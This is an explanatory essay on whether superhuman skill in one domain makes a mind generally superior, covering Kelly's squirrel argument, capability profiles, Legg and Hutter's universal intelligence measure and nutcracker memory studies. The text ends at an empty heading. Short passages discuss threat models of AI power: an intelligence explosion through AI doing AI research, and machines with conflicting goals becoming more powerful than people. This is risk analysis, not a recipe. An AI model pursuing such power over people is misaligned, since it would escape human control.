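# Does superhuman ability in one domain make a mind superior in general?

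## The squirrel, the calculator and the question they raise

Some animals and machines do one kind of thinking better than any person can. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers disagree about how much such an ability reveals about the rest of a mind. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, gave a well-known statement of the problem in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), an essay against the prediction that computers will soon become so much smarter than people that they take over. He wrote that a squirrel can remember the exact locations of several thousand acorns for years, so squirrels exceed humans in that one type of cognition. Nobody concludes that squirrels are the smarter species, and Kelly's explanation was that the memory comes "bundled with some other modes that are dim compared to ours" in a squirrel's mind. He gave no source for the acorn figure, but his argument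 does not depend on the exact number.

He then turned to machines. A pocket calculator does arithmetic far better than people do. Kelly said any search engine can memorise every word on six billion web pages, which no person can do at all. Even so, he wrote, we don't call Google a superhuman AI, because we do many things better than it does. He compared this with physical strength. After two centuries of industry, machines as a group beat any individual at running, lifting and precise cutting, yet no single machine beats an average person at everything he or she does. Kelly concluded that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore a meaningless phrase.

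Kelly's opponents accept the same kind of example. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) was one of Kelly's targets, had already listed bats that interpret sonar better than people do, calculators that beat us at arithmetic and chess programs that beat us at chess. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) quote the passage in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. Bostrom commented that specialised software will have many uses, but that more profound issues arise only with machines general enough to substitute for people across the board. The two sides therefore mostly agree on the facts about squirrels and calculators but disagree about what follows from them.

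### Capability profiles

Kelly's bundle is easier to reason about as a list. A *capability profile* lists how well one mind or system does in each of many domains. A *domain* is a family of tasks that use much the same ability, such as chess or memory for places. The scores in the table below are made up for illustration. On this scale, 0 means no ability, 5 an ordinary adult, 9 the best people in the world, and 10 anything better.

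| Domain | Squirrel | Calculator | Chess program | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering where food is buried | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Arithmetic | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Chess | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Conversation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Guessing what others are about to do | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Learning an unfamiliar task | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The squirrel, the calculator and the chess program each beat the person in one row of the table and lose in all the others. These results depend largely on which rows the table includes. If it had twenty rows for different kinds of arithmetic problem and one for everything else, the calculator would look far superior to the person.

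There is no agreed list of domains. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) uses ten "cognitive faculties", including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with the breadth of a human mind.) In a later essay, *The Periodic Table of Cognition*, Kelly asked ChatGPT for a list and got 49 elements, many of which he suspected were not distinct.

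Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind also propose a way to replace invented scores with real ones. Researchers would give an AI system a wide range of tasks for each faculty, using questions that could not have appeared in its training data. They would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The system's score for each faculty would be the percentage of those adults it outperforms. The paper's own profiles are hypothetical because good tests for attention, learning, metacognition (keeping track of one's own thinking) and social cognition are still largely missing.

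There are estimates for actual systems on other scales. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) profiles several AI systems on eight dimensions. Their strongest dimensions included language, social cognition and semantic memory (knowledge of facts and word meanings). Their weakest included action planning and object permanence (understanding that things still exist when out of sight).

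### Narrow, general and superintelligent

A system is *superhuman in a domain* when it does better there than the best people do, though some writers use the word for anything better than average. The stricter usage matches the top level in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), where a superhuman system outperforms 100% of humans. Yudkowsky, in *Superintelligent*, distinguishes between a weakly superhuman machine, which beats all humans most of the time and most humans all of the time, and a strongly superhuman one, which beats all humans by a significant margin. He adds a further grade, "optimal", for performance that nobody can improve on. A machine that plays perfect noughts and crosses is optimal even though it cannot beat a careful person, who will always draw.

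Morris and colleagues distinguish depth, which is how well a system performs, from breadth, which is how widely it performs. A *narrow system* works in only one domain or a few, however well it does there. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) includes a version of their grid that puts the chess program Stockfish in the superhuman row and the narrow column, next to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The calculator is also in the narrow column, but in the row for software that is not AI. Chilson and Schwitzgebel illustrate narrowness with a self-driving car, which cannot submit a valid move when shown a chessboard, and a chess program, which could not find its way to city hall even if it were the best at chess.

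A *general system* works across many different domains, but the boundary between general and narrow systems is blurry. Morris and colleagues sorted systems into these two categories. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria for AI agents, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this split. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they instead proposed five levels of generality, based on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied those tasks are. Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and deny any sharp break, since every intelligence is narrow in some ways. People cannot sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and most human plans would fail quickly in the deep sea.

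At the far end is *superintelligence*, which Bostrom tentatively defined as a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Wilks (2019), a computer scientist, explained that a definition of this sort needs to cover many domains because computers have long outdone people in narrow ones, from arithmetic to chess, and a pocket calculator would otherwise qualify. "Greatly" excludes a machine that is only slightly ahead everywhere. "Of interest" ties the definition to human concerns, so a machine could still qualify even if a bat outdid it at sonar.

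*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) requires the same breadth and excludes AlphaFold and the Go program AlphaGo by name, because each is superhuman in only one domain. Its standard for depth is much higher than most, since a superintelligence would have to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem. A lower standard is enough for asking what a squirrel or a calculator shows, so here *general superiority* means being better than people, by any margin, in all or practically all the domains that matter to them.

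### Three senses of "imply"

Whether superiority in one domain implies general superiority depends on what "imply" means, and people might mean at least three things by it.

**A logical guarantee.** On this reading, anything that beats people in one domain must beat them in practically all domains. Let *a*ᵢ be the score of an animal or machine in domain *i*, and *h*ᵢ a person's score. Superiority in one domain means that *a*ₖ > *h*ₖ for some domain *k*, and general superiority means that *a*ᵢ > *h*ᵢ for practically every *i*. The first does not imply the second, because it places no constraint on scores outside domain *k*. A calculator is a counterexample, since it beats everyone at long division but cannot hold a conversation.

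Being ahead in one row would guarantee being ahead in all of them if a single underlying quantity determined every score, by the same rules for every mind, so that more of it always meant a higher score in every row. This is the ladder of intelligence that Kelly attacked, with small animals on the low rungs and geniuses near the top. A squirrel can't be placed on that ladder, because it scores above us in one row and below us in the next.

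Someone who accepts all of that may still think a superhuman score makes general superiority more likely. In probabilistic terms, an observation *E* is evidence for a hypothesis *G* when *E* is more probable if *G* is true than if it is false: P(*E* | *G*) > P(*E* | not *G*). Perfect sums are weak evidence of a general mind because narrow devices also produce them easily.

Intelligence tests are a harder case. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow that, in people, the puzzle-solving these tests measure may correlate with a broader set of abilities, although they note that the tests have serious critics. Current language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) also score above the human average. Chilson and Schwitzgebel do not think this shows human-level general intelligence, because the correlation holds, at best, within one species. An above-average score is not superhuman in the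 strict sense, but a perfect score would raise the same difficulty. If they are right, a score that is decent evidence of a schoolchild's broader abilities could be poor evidence of a machine's. The inference depends on which abilities tend to occur together in that kind of mind, and why.

A system that lacks general superiority today might still be superhuman at something that allows it, or its makers, to achieve it. The standard example is designing AI. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a sufficiently clever machine would surpass us at designing machines, among other intellectual activities, and could therefore design still better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Chess offers no such route, because a stronger chess program does not help anyone build a machine that can talk.

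Good's argument starts from an "ultraintelligent machine" that already far surpasses people in *all* intellectual activities, including machine design, rather than from a narrow system. In the third sense, the question is whether a system could take the same step from design to better designs if it began with skill at machine design and little else. Genewein and colleagues describe a loop of this kind, in which AI systems speed up AI research, which in turn yields faster and perhaps more capable AI systems.

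*Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's third chapter, describes a related distinction he drew. Different forms of superintelligence are good at different tasks, so they differ in "direct reach". But each could eventually bring about the others, so their "indirect reach" may be the same.

Superhuman ability in one domain can be evidence that a system already has other abilities nobody has checked yet. A separate role, easily confused with this one, is as a means of gaining abilities the system lacks or of building a different system that has them. For example, a system that could do nothing except AI research might build a successor that does everything, and remain as lopsided as before. Whether that could happen depends on the domain and what else progress in it requires. Kelly, for one, argued that inventing new kinds of mind takes experiments and data as well as intelligence.

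### Who disagrees, and what turns on it

Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, answered Kelly in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. He wrote that superintelligence could exist even if all of Kelly's objections were true, because it only needs to outperform us and need not resemble human intelligence or grow without limit. Felten expected that if machine intelligence remained multidimensional, machines would overtake people gradually, in one dimension after another.

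Chilson and Schwitzgebel, both philosophers, are closer to Kelly's view. They expect AI to go on combining superhuman strengths with odd deficits, and would like to drop the sequence of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues keep the sequence, but they also expect the first human-level AGI to be superhuman already on many tasks. Kelly ended his essay by conceding that he could be wrong and that someone might yet discover a universal measure of intelligence. In February 2026, he wrote in *Three Modes of Cognition* that language models greatly exceed people in book knowledge but lack a reliable grasp of the physical world and the ability to learn from their mistakes.

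The dispute has become more practical since 2017, because the AI systems now in wide use have a broader range of abilities than a calculator but are not superior to people at everything. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, call them "jagged" because they perform at expert level on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) gives an example. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, kept proposing invalid positions while working on a chess endgame problem. It had a chess library loaded and coding ability described in the paper as superhuman, so it could have written a check for its own answers, but it continued with the failing strategy. Newer versions may well manage this problem, but an observer who had seen only the coding would have misjudged the system's other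 abilities.

People can make that mistake in either direction, taking a high score on an intelligence test as proof of a broadly humanlike mind, or one bizarre blunder as proof that there is no real ability behind the score. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject both inferences because performance on one task is too little evidence of ability on others. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) adds that developers often use a system's strengths to work around its weaknesses, which can create a fragile illusion of generality.

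The second and third senses call for different precautions against harm from AI systems. If a superhuman result in mathematics is good evidence of wider ability, regulators and developers have reason to test for dangerous skills that nobody has yet seen the system use. If mastery of AI research is a means to everything else, they need to monitor that domain even in a system that still fails at things a child can do.

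## Whether one mind can be called smarter than another

A squirrel's memory can be evidence of general superiority only if the idea of general superiority makes sense, and Kelly thought it did not. The first of his five objections to superhuman AI is that intelligence has many dimensions and no single metric combines them, so "smarter than humans" has no meaning. The two premises are reasonable, but the conclusion does not follow from them.

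### Kelly's argument, step by step

Kelly described intelligence as a complex of many modes of thinking, each of which varies by degrees. The human modes he listed were deduction, induction, symbolic reasoning, emotional intelligence, spatial logic, and short-term and long-term memory. He also suggested a test using animals. If intelligence were one quantity, we should be able to rank animals as different as an octopus, a parrot, a squirrel and a gorilla by how much they have, but nobody has evidence of such a ranking.

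Kelly added an analogy with evolution. People used to picture species on a ladder with humans at the top. The biologist David Hillis instead drew them all on the rim of a disk, bacteria alongside people, because every living species has the same three billion years of successful reproduction behind it. Kelly concluded that intelligence has no ladder either. The analogy is weak because species with equally old lineages can still differ in ability, as cheetahs and tortoises do in speed. The line-up of animals supports his conclusion better, but it shows only that evidence is missing, and Kelly allowed that animals might share some general intelligence that nobody has measured.

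Felten left this step open, calling it an old debate in human psychology on which he had no informed opinion. He noted that AI researchers had mostly built separate solutions to separate problems, but said a single capability might one day replace them. The rest of the argument can be tested by assuming Kelly is right that intelligence has many dimensions.

Kelly compared intelligence with complexity. He argued that we have no measurement that would tell us whether a cucumber is more complex than a Boeing 747, so we can hardly say whether one mind is more complex than another, or smarter. He was right that scientists have not agreed on a metric, but metrics do exist. Two AI researchers had published one ten years before his essay, and anybody can make another by averaging a list of test scores. Chilson and Schwitzgebel have since made the better argument that there are too many possible metrics,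 that they disagree, and that it is hard to see what would make one of them correct.

Even if no metric of intelligence is correct, "smarter than humans" may still mean something. Felten used the example of baseball. A centre fielder has to run, throw, tell balls from strikes, hit accurately and hit with power. Every major-league centre fielder is vastly better at the job than Felten because each is far better than him at all of these skills. Intelligence could also have several components, and one mind could still be superior in all of them.

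A reader who commented on Felten's post found the example too easy. We know fairly well which skills make up centre field and can measure them objectively, but the reader asked whether the same is true of intelligence. This is a fair worry about evidence. It would be hard to establish that a mind beats people in every component of intelligence, but Kelly needed to show that this claim has no content. The comparison is also easier in baseball because the game determines which skills count, and intelligence has no equivalent.

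Kelly's essay contains comparisons that his conclusion would rule out. He predicted that "no one entity will do all we do better", partly because he thought that abilities trade off against one another. That prediction is meaningful because it could turn out true or false, and an entity that proved it false would be smarter than humans in an ordinary sense. He also listed kinds of mind that might be superior to ours in some way, beginning with one like a human mind but faster. If that mind gave the same answers sooner, it would be faster than ours and equal to it in every other respect.

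### Dominance and weighted scores

The faster mind and the centre fielders both show *dominance*. Let *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ be the scores of minds A and B in domain *i*. A dominates B if *a*ᵢ ≥ *b*ᵢ in every domain and *a*ᵢ > *b*ᵢ in at least one. Felten's fielders beat him in every skill, although dominance requires a higher score in only one.

The table below gives made-up scores out of 10 for a squirrel, a person and an imaginary mind called D. (The scale differs from that of the earlier table.) The last two columns give averages of each mind's scores, weighted differently.

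| Mind | Place memory | Arithmetic | Language | Equal weights | Weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squirrel | 9 | 1 | 0 | 3.3 | 7.3 |
| Person | 5 | 4 | 9 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 10 | 7.3 | 6.4 |

D dominates the person. The squirrel has better place memory than either of them but is worse on everything else, so dominance doesn't rank it against either one. Mathematicians call a ranking with gaps like this a partial order.

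Weights fill the gaps. Give each domain a positive weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and a mind's overall score is

*w*₁ × *a*₁ + *w*₂ × *a*₂ + *w*₃ × *a*₃.

With equal weights, the person scores well above the squirrel, 6.0 to 3.3. With weights of 0.8 for place memory and 0.1 each for arithmetic and language, the squirrel scores 7.3 and the person 5.3, and the squirrel also scores above D. If arithmetic and language share the remaining weight equally, the squirrel outscores the person once place memory has more than 60% of the total weight.

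D ranks above the person under any positive weights, because its lead is *w*₁ + 2*w*₂ + *w*₃, which is always more than zero. In general, one mind dominates another exactly when it ranks higher under every set of positive weights. If each mind is better than the other at something, some weights favour the first and some favour the second.

Dominance also requires less information than a weighted sum. To say that D beats the person at arithmetic, we only need to know who is better at arithmetic. For a weighted sum, we also need a common unit for the scores. If researchers scored place memory by counting remembered nuts, the squirrel's score would be in the thousands and would outweigh all the others unless they adjusted the weights.

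But dominance gets rarer as the list of domains gets longer. Suppose scores in different domains were unrelated and two minds were equally likely to win each one. With three domains, one of the two would win all of them a quarter of the time. With the ten faculties in Google DeepMind's proposal, the chance falls to 1 in 512, and with the 49 elements on the list Kelly got from ChatGPT, it is almost zero. Dominance would be much more common if abilities tended to rise and fall together, so how many pairs of minds we can rank this way is partly an empirical question.

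### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter proposed the metric that predates Kelly's essay in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They noted that the result of an ordinary intelligence test depends on which problems it includes and how much each counts, and that culture, values and theory influence those choices. They wanted weights that would not depend on any particular culture or species.

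Legg and Hutter began by informally defining intelligence as a measure of "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is whatever responds to them with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins both coins if the guess is correct. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, but a clever player would notice if the coins were biased and change the guess. Legg and Hutter thought that seemingly any game, test or problem would fit this form.

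Their list of domains contains every environment whose behaviour, including any element of chance, a computer program could describe. The agent's score in an environment is the total reward it can expect there, which cannot exceed 1. Equal weights are impossible because the list is infinite, so they gave simpler environments more weight. The complexity of an environment is, roughly, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, and each extra bit halves the weight. In symbols, the universal intelligence of an agent *π* is

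Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*),

where the sum runs over every environment *μ*, *K*(*μ*) is the environment's complexity and *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the agent's expected reward in it. An environment of 10 bits has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one of 20 bits about one in a million. Complexity differs from difficulty here. An intricate world that paid the full reward whatever the agent did would need a long program, but would be very easy.

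*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), a paper on energy efficiency, replaces the infinite list with a finite set of tasks, each with its own weight and a performance score between 0 and 1. The result is the same kind of weighted sum as in the squirrel example.

Legg and Hutter justified their weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Nearly everyone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits the same four numbers but gives 58 as the fifth. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, so they already reward using the razor, and Legg and Hutter wanted their measure to do so too.

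Narrow superhuman ability counts for very little on this scale. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, does extremely well in one environment, but that environment has a tiny weight, and Deep Blue does badly in the others. Legg and Hutter placed it below a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have paid off in the past. The learner takes the best action nine times in ten and otherwise acts at random. A calculator would presumably score no higher than Deep Blue.

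They were much less sure about people. A large part of the human brain is specialised for handling input from the senses, and they acknowledged that a person's universal intelligence might not be very high compared with that of some learning algorithms. Because nobody knows how humans score on this scale, we can't yet use it to determine which machines are smarter than humans.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly either, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for everything. Legg and Hutter accepted this and called their formula a definition rather than a test. The score could be approximated by testing an agent in a large random sample of environments. Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, still use the idea when they describe AI progress as movement along a continuum of machine intelligence with "Universal AI" at its end.

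A more serious objection is that the weights are less neutral than they look. A program's length depends on the language it is written in or, more formally, on the choice of reference universal Turing machine (an idealised general-purpose computer). Changing the reference machine changes program lengths by at most a fixed amount, which is harmless for many purposes but can reverse the ranking of two agents. Legg and Hutter conceded this, though they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines as long as the reference machine was simple.

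Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large the effect can be. They picked an arbitrary rule of behaviour and constructed an environment that acts normally while the agent follows the rule, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. By choosing a reference machine that gives this environment a very large weight, they could bring any rule that a computer can follow as close as they liked to the maximum score. They could also push AIXI, the theoretical agent that scores highest under the original weights, as close as they liked to the minimum. A pocket calculator follows a rule that a computer can follow, so some legitimate version of the measure puts it near the top. Leike and Hutter concluded that the score is "entirely subjective".

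Nobody would seriously propose those weights, and the proof does not show that sensible reference machines disagree very much. But excluding contrived machines requires a principle for distinguishing them from natural ones, and Leike and Hutter wrote that no such principle was in sight.

Other objections would apply even if somebody found the natural machine. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100 bits. This favours agents that do well in simple worlds. A conversation or a lawsuit would presumably take a much longer program to describe, so the activities people care about would hardly affect the score.

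*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to judge agents by their decisions across a wide range of environments, but rejects using Occam's razor to weight those environments. The razor is advice about which hypothesis to believe, and it doesn't by itself show that success in a simple environment is worth more than success in a complicated one.

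### Chilson and Schwitzgebel's case against any single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel start from almost the same informal definition as Legg and Hutter but reach the opposite conclusion. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many types of goal and environment, and an agent can be good with some and hopeless with others. Reducing this to one number means dividing tasks into types, weighting the types, scoring the system on each and combining the results. They allow for a formula that heavily penalizes a system for failing at something important. But they argue that, whatever the formula, if Model X rates a system's intelligence at 3.56, some about equally plausible Model Y will give a very different answer.

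How abilities are divided into domains can matter as much as how the domains are weighted. Suppose somebody splits place memory into four domains, such as memory for landmarks, distances, directions and depths, and each mind keeps its old place-memory score in all four. With arithmetic and language, there are now six domains. If all six have equal weight, the squirrel beats the person 6.2 to 5.5, even though nobody deliberately favoured it.

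Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that a single faculty underlies performance in every domain. Such a faculty would give the weights a factual basis. Picking out objects in a cluttered scene takes extremely complex processing, but it is not obvious that this ability belongs with the ability to solve verbal puzzles. Leaving vision out would exclude a huge part of human thinking and much of what AI researchers have worked on. Psychologists also distinguish crystallised intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge and skill, from fluid intelligence, which is flexible reasoning. Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no way to determine how much of one is equivalent to a given amount of the other.

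They also reject using the human pattern of abilities as the standard for comparing minds. Apes presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling, so it's unclear why humans should be the standard rather than apes. People learn languages easily and find abstract logic hard, and machines that shared those tendencies would score higher on a scale based on humans.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument works well against precise scores and close comparisons. There may be no answer to whether a well-read slow learner is smarter than a quick one who knows very little. But the argument does not make every comparison arbitrary, because reasonable scales can give different numbers but the same order. They say that chess machines and self-driving cars have much more limited capacities than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". Strictly, that ranks breadth, but on their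 account a mind with a broader range of goals and environments has a more general intelligence.

The same thing happens in the worked example. If people disagree about the exact weights but accept that each of the three original domains deserves between a tenth and half of the total, the person beats the squirrel under every permitted weighting. The closest result is 5.0 to 4.9, when place memory has half the weight and language a tenth. Those limits are also a matter of judgement, but people could agree on them far more easily than on exact weights.

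### Why "practically all" is needed

Dominance avoids the problem of weights, but it sets an impossible standard. Suppose that D beats every person at ten thousand tasks, but one grandmother can tell from the footsteps on the stairs which grandchild is coming up, and D can't. Then D does not dominate her, however much it improves at anything else. By the same standard, people aren't smarter than squirrels, because squirrels are better at finding the nuts they have buried.

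Leike and Hutter proved an extreme version of this. If the list contains every computable environment, it produces no ranking, because no rule of behaviour dominates any other. Wherever two rules would choose differently, some environment rewards the first choice and punishes the second, and another does the reverse.

The definition of *general superiority* is looser in two ways. It requires a lead in only "practically all" domains, which allows for a few losses, and it counts only domains that matter to people, which excludes trivial ones. D qualifies despite the footsteps, but a calculator still fails because it loses in nearly every domain.

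Some arbitrariness remains, because nobody has said how many losses are too many, and the number depends on how finely we divide the domains. Simply counting losses also leaves out how much worse some are than others. A machine might beat people in 99 domains out of 100 but be unable to learn from its mistakes, which would cause trouble in many of those 99 over time.

The choice of "domains that matter" also openly reflects human interests. Dolphins would choose different domains, and we would do badly in them. A human list is fine if the question is whether machines will outdo people at the things people care about, but it would be a mistake to treat the answer as a neutral judgment of which mind is better.

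### Comparing only the abilities that change the world

*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, an essay on the risks of AI, replies to Kelly and tries to shorten the list without relying on human tastes. It argues that it hardly matters whether we speak of higher intelligence or different thinking styles, and that we need to compare only the skills that let an agent predict and influence the actual world. Its test is whether an agent could do this more powerfully than humans collectively can. The essay regards Legg and Hutter's definition as a good formal approach that includes many irrelevant dimensions.

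This gives us a purpose to judge intelligence by, somewhat as baseball gives us one for judging centre fielders. The squirrel's memory no longer counts, because it has so little effect on anything except nuts. Deciding how much weight to give each skill also becomes less of a problem, at least in principle. If two agents with opposed goals competed, the outcome would depend on how much each skill was worth, so nobody would have to set the weights beforehand.

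We don't know which skills belong on the list. The essay acknowledges this and adds that human-style thinking is probably not the best kind for the job. The answer would also vary with circumstances, since persuasion is far more useful in an election than in a flood. The list also leaves out abilities that people value for other reasons, such as consoling a friend, so a machine that did better on the listed skills might still lack general superiority as defined here.

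Those omissions are reasonable for someone worried about machines whose goals conflict with ours. The essay argues that the situation would become dangerous if even a fairly short list of relevant problems were trivial for an AI and impossible for us. A machine could do worse than people in most domains and still be more powerful than we are.

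## What animal memory specialists can and cannot do

Squirrels remember where they bury their nuts, but Kelly's claim that they remember several thousand acorns for years is much stronger than experiments support. The best evidence that an animal can have an outstanding memory for places without being cleverer in general comes from Clark's nutcracker, a bird.

### What squirrels remember

Jacobs and Liman (1991), in *Grey squirrels remember the locations of buried nuts*, tested whether grey squirrels find buried nuts by smell, as biologists had long assumed. Eight hand-raised males each spent time alone in an outdoor enclosure of about 4.6 by 9.8 metres and buried about ten hazelnuts. The researchers dug these up and smoothed over the holes. After 2, 4 or 12 days, they buried fresh nuts in the squirrel's own sites and in an equal number of sites that other squirrels had chosen. The squirrel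 then came back and could collect as many nuts as it had buried. Every nut was fresh and the researchers wore gloves to handle them, so a squirrel that relied entirely on smell should have had no preference for its own sites.

Habit could also have led the squirrels to their own nuts. They liked to bury nuts near the back and side walls, so a squirrel that returned to its favourite corner would find some of its own even if it remembered none of them. To allow for this, Jacobs and Liman counted only the nuts inside the area that each squirrel searched. In the two-day trials, that area held on average 1.3 nuts at the squirrel's own sites for every nut at another squirrel's site, but the squirrels collected 2.7 nuts from their own sites for every one from another's. After 4 or 12 days, the ratio was 1.6 for the nuts available and 2.3 for the nuts collected. The squirrels also favoured their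 own sites when another squirrel's site was closer.

Smell still helped the squirrels. They always found at least one nut at a site they had not chosen and so could not have remembered. Jacobs and Liman suggested that memory might matter most in winter, when snow covers the nuts.

Ten nuts is far fewer than several thousand, and Jacobs and Liman said their experiment did not address how many sites a squirrel can remember. A larger test by Isabel MacDonald, a biologist at Exeter University, found that grey squirrels could remember 24 buried nuts for up to 62 days, while red squirrels seemed to have forgotten theirs after 34 days. Wildlife Online's *Squirrel Food & Feeding*, which describes her work, warns that she tested only a handful of animals. Scientific American's *Do Squirrels Remember Where They Buried Their Nuts?* also reports that grey squirrels remembered 24 sites for two months.

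Kelly's "several thousand" is a fair figure for how many nuts a wild squirrel may bury, but nobody has shown that it remembers them all. "For years" looks wrong. According to Jacobs and Liman, a grey squirrel probably leaves a nut in the ground for eight or nine months at most, so it would have little use for a longer memory. The University of Exeter's *Squirrels have long memory for problem solving* reports that grey squirrels quickly remembered how to solve a food puzzle they had not seen for almost two years, but that is a different kind of memory from remembering where nuts are buried.

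Squirrels may also make the task easier by burying their nuts in an orderly way. To find out whether squirrels group nuts by type, Delgado and Jacobs (2017), in *Caching for where and what*, gave 45 wild fox squirrels 16 nuts each, four from each of four species, and used GPS to map where the nuts went. Squirrels that collected all their nuts from one place kept the species apart. Those that collected each nut from a different place did not, and seem to have followed a simpler rule, avoiding spots they had already used. Following a rule like these could save a squirrel from having to remember every nut separately, but a map of where the nuts went can't show whether grouping made them easier to find.

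### Clark's nutcracker

The nutcracker is a relative of the crow that lives in the mountains of western North America. In a good year for pine cones, one bird buries between 22,000 and 33,000 seeds in more than 7,000 places, according to Balda and Kamil in *Linking Life Zones, Life History Traits, Ecology, and Spatial Cognition*. It spends less than 30 seconds at each place and may return months later, when snow has covered the ground or the surrounding plants have died. Conifer seeds make up at least 80% of its winter diet, and it also feeds them to its young.

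Nutcrackers often eat a seed where they dig it up, so the shells show which digs succeeded. Most researchers have found a success rate of about 80%. Stanford University's *Finding Hidden Caches* puts it at about two in three early in the year, before rodents have started finding the seeds. It adds that the unsuccessful beak marks cluster around the successful ones, as they would if a bird knew roughly where to look. Both rates are far too high for random digging. But they cover only the places where the birds dug, so they don't measure how many of the 7,000 places a bird remembers. A bird that remembered a thousand and dug only there could have the same success rate.

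Field observers usually can't tell which bird buried a seed or how long ago, so Balda and Kamil had birds bury seeds indoors, in cups of sand set into the floor of a large room. They removed all signs of digging before each bird returned. They compared nutcrackers with three kinds of jay from the same part of Arizona. Nutcrackers and pinyon jays depend heavily on buried seeds in winter. Scrub jays and Mexican jays live lower down, where winters are milder, and depend on them less. If dependence on buried seeds had shaped memory, nutcrackers and pinyon jays should do best.

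In *Long-term spatial memory in four seed-caching corvid species* (1997), Bednekoff, Balda and colleagues tested how well four species of corvid, the crow family, remembered where they had buried seeds after 10, 60, 150 and 250 days. Each seed was in one of six neighbouring holes, so a bird digging at random would make zero to five errors before finding it, or 2.5 on average. All four species averaged fewer errors than that at every delay. Nutcrackers and pinyon jays were more accurate than the other two species, but only modestly accurate after 150 and 250 days. In an earlier experiment, nutcrackers remembered their sites for up to 285 days.

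This is good evidence that nutcrackers have a better memory for places than scrub jays, but it does not show that they are superhuman. The only direct comparison with a person seems to be one Susan Milius describes in *Science News*. Balda had one of his graduate students hide seeds, and 30 days later the student found only about half as many as a bird typically did. One student can't represent the people with the best memories, and may have had little practice at burying seeds. The comparison between birds is more useful here because it can show whether a species that is better in one domain is also better in others.

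### Colours and positions

In *Performance of 4 seed-caching corvid species in operant tests*, Olson and colleagues (1995) gave nutcrackers and three species of jay two almost identical memory tasks, one for colour and one for position.

The birds worked in a box with a computer screen at one end and a key and a feeder at the other. In the colour task, a red or green spot appeared in the middle of the screen. The bird pecked it and the screen went blank. The bird then had to go to the other end and peck a yellow light, which made a red spot and a green spot appear on the screen. To earn food, it had to choose the colour it had *not* just seen.

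Once the birds had learned the task, the researchers measured how long they could remember the colour by adding a delay before the final choice. The delay grew by 0.1 seconds after every correct answer and shrank by 0.2 seconds after every mistake, so a bird that was right more than two-thirds of the time would face longer and longer delays until its memory began to fail. A bird's score was the delay it could reach.

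The species did not differ significantly. If anything, nutcrackers and scrub jays did worst, and the two jays that live in permanent flocks did best. Balda and Kamil suggested that social life may demand other kinds of thinking, but this is speculative because the differences could be due to chance.

The same birds then did the position task. A spot lit up in one of two places on the screen. After the trip to the other end of the box, two identical spots appeared, one in the old place and one in a new place, and the bird had to choose the new one. The delays grew and shrank as before. Nutcrackers were far better than all three jays on this task.

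Balda and Kamil argued from these results that the nutcrackers' lead did not come from general intelligence, from coping better with captivity or from being better at taking tests. Any of these advantages should have helped with colours too, since the box, the birds and the procedure were the same.

This is strong evidence that the nutcrackers' advantage is limited, but it has some gaps. The species did not differ significantly on colours, but an experiment can easily miss a small difference. Colour was also the only non-spatial ability tested. A later study of a different skill fits the same pattern. Two nutcrackers learned to associate pictures with a left or right response, and could remember a little over 500. Pigeons, which don't bury food, remembered about 800 in the same kind of test.

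### How far the advantage extends

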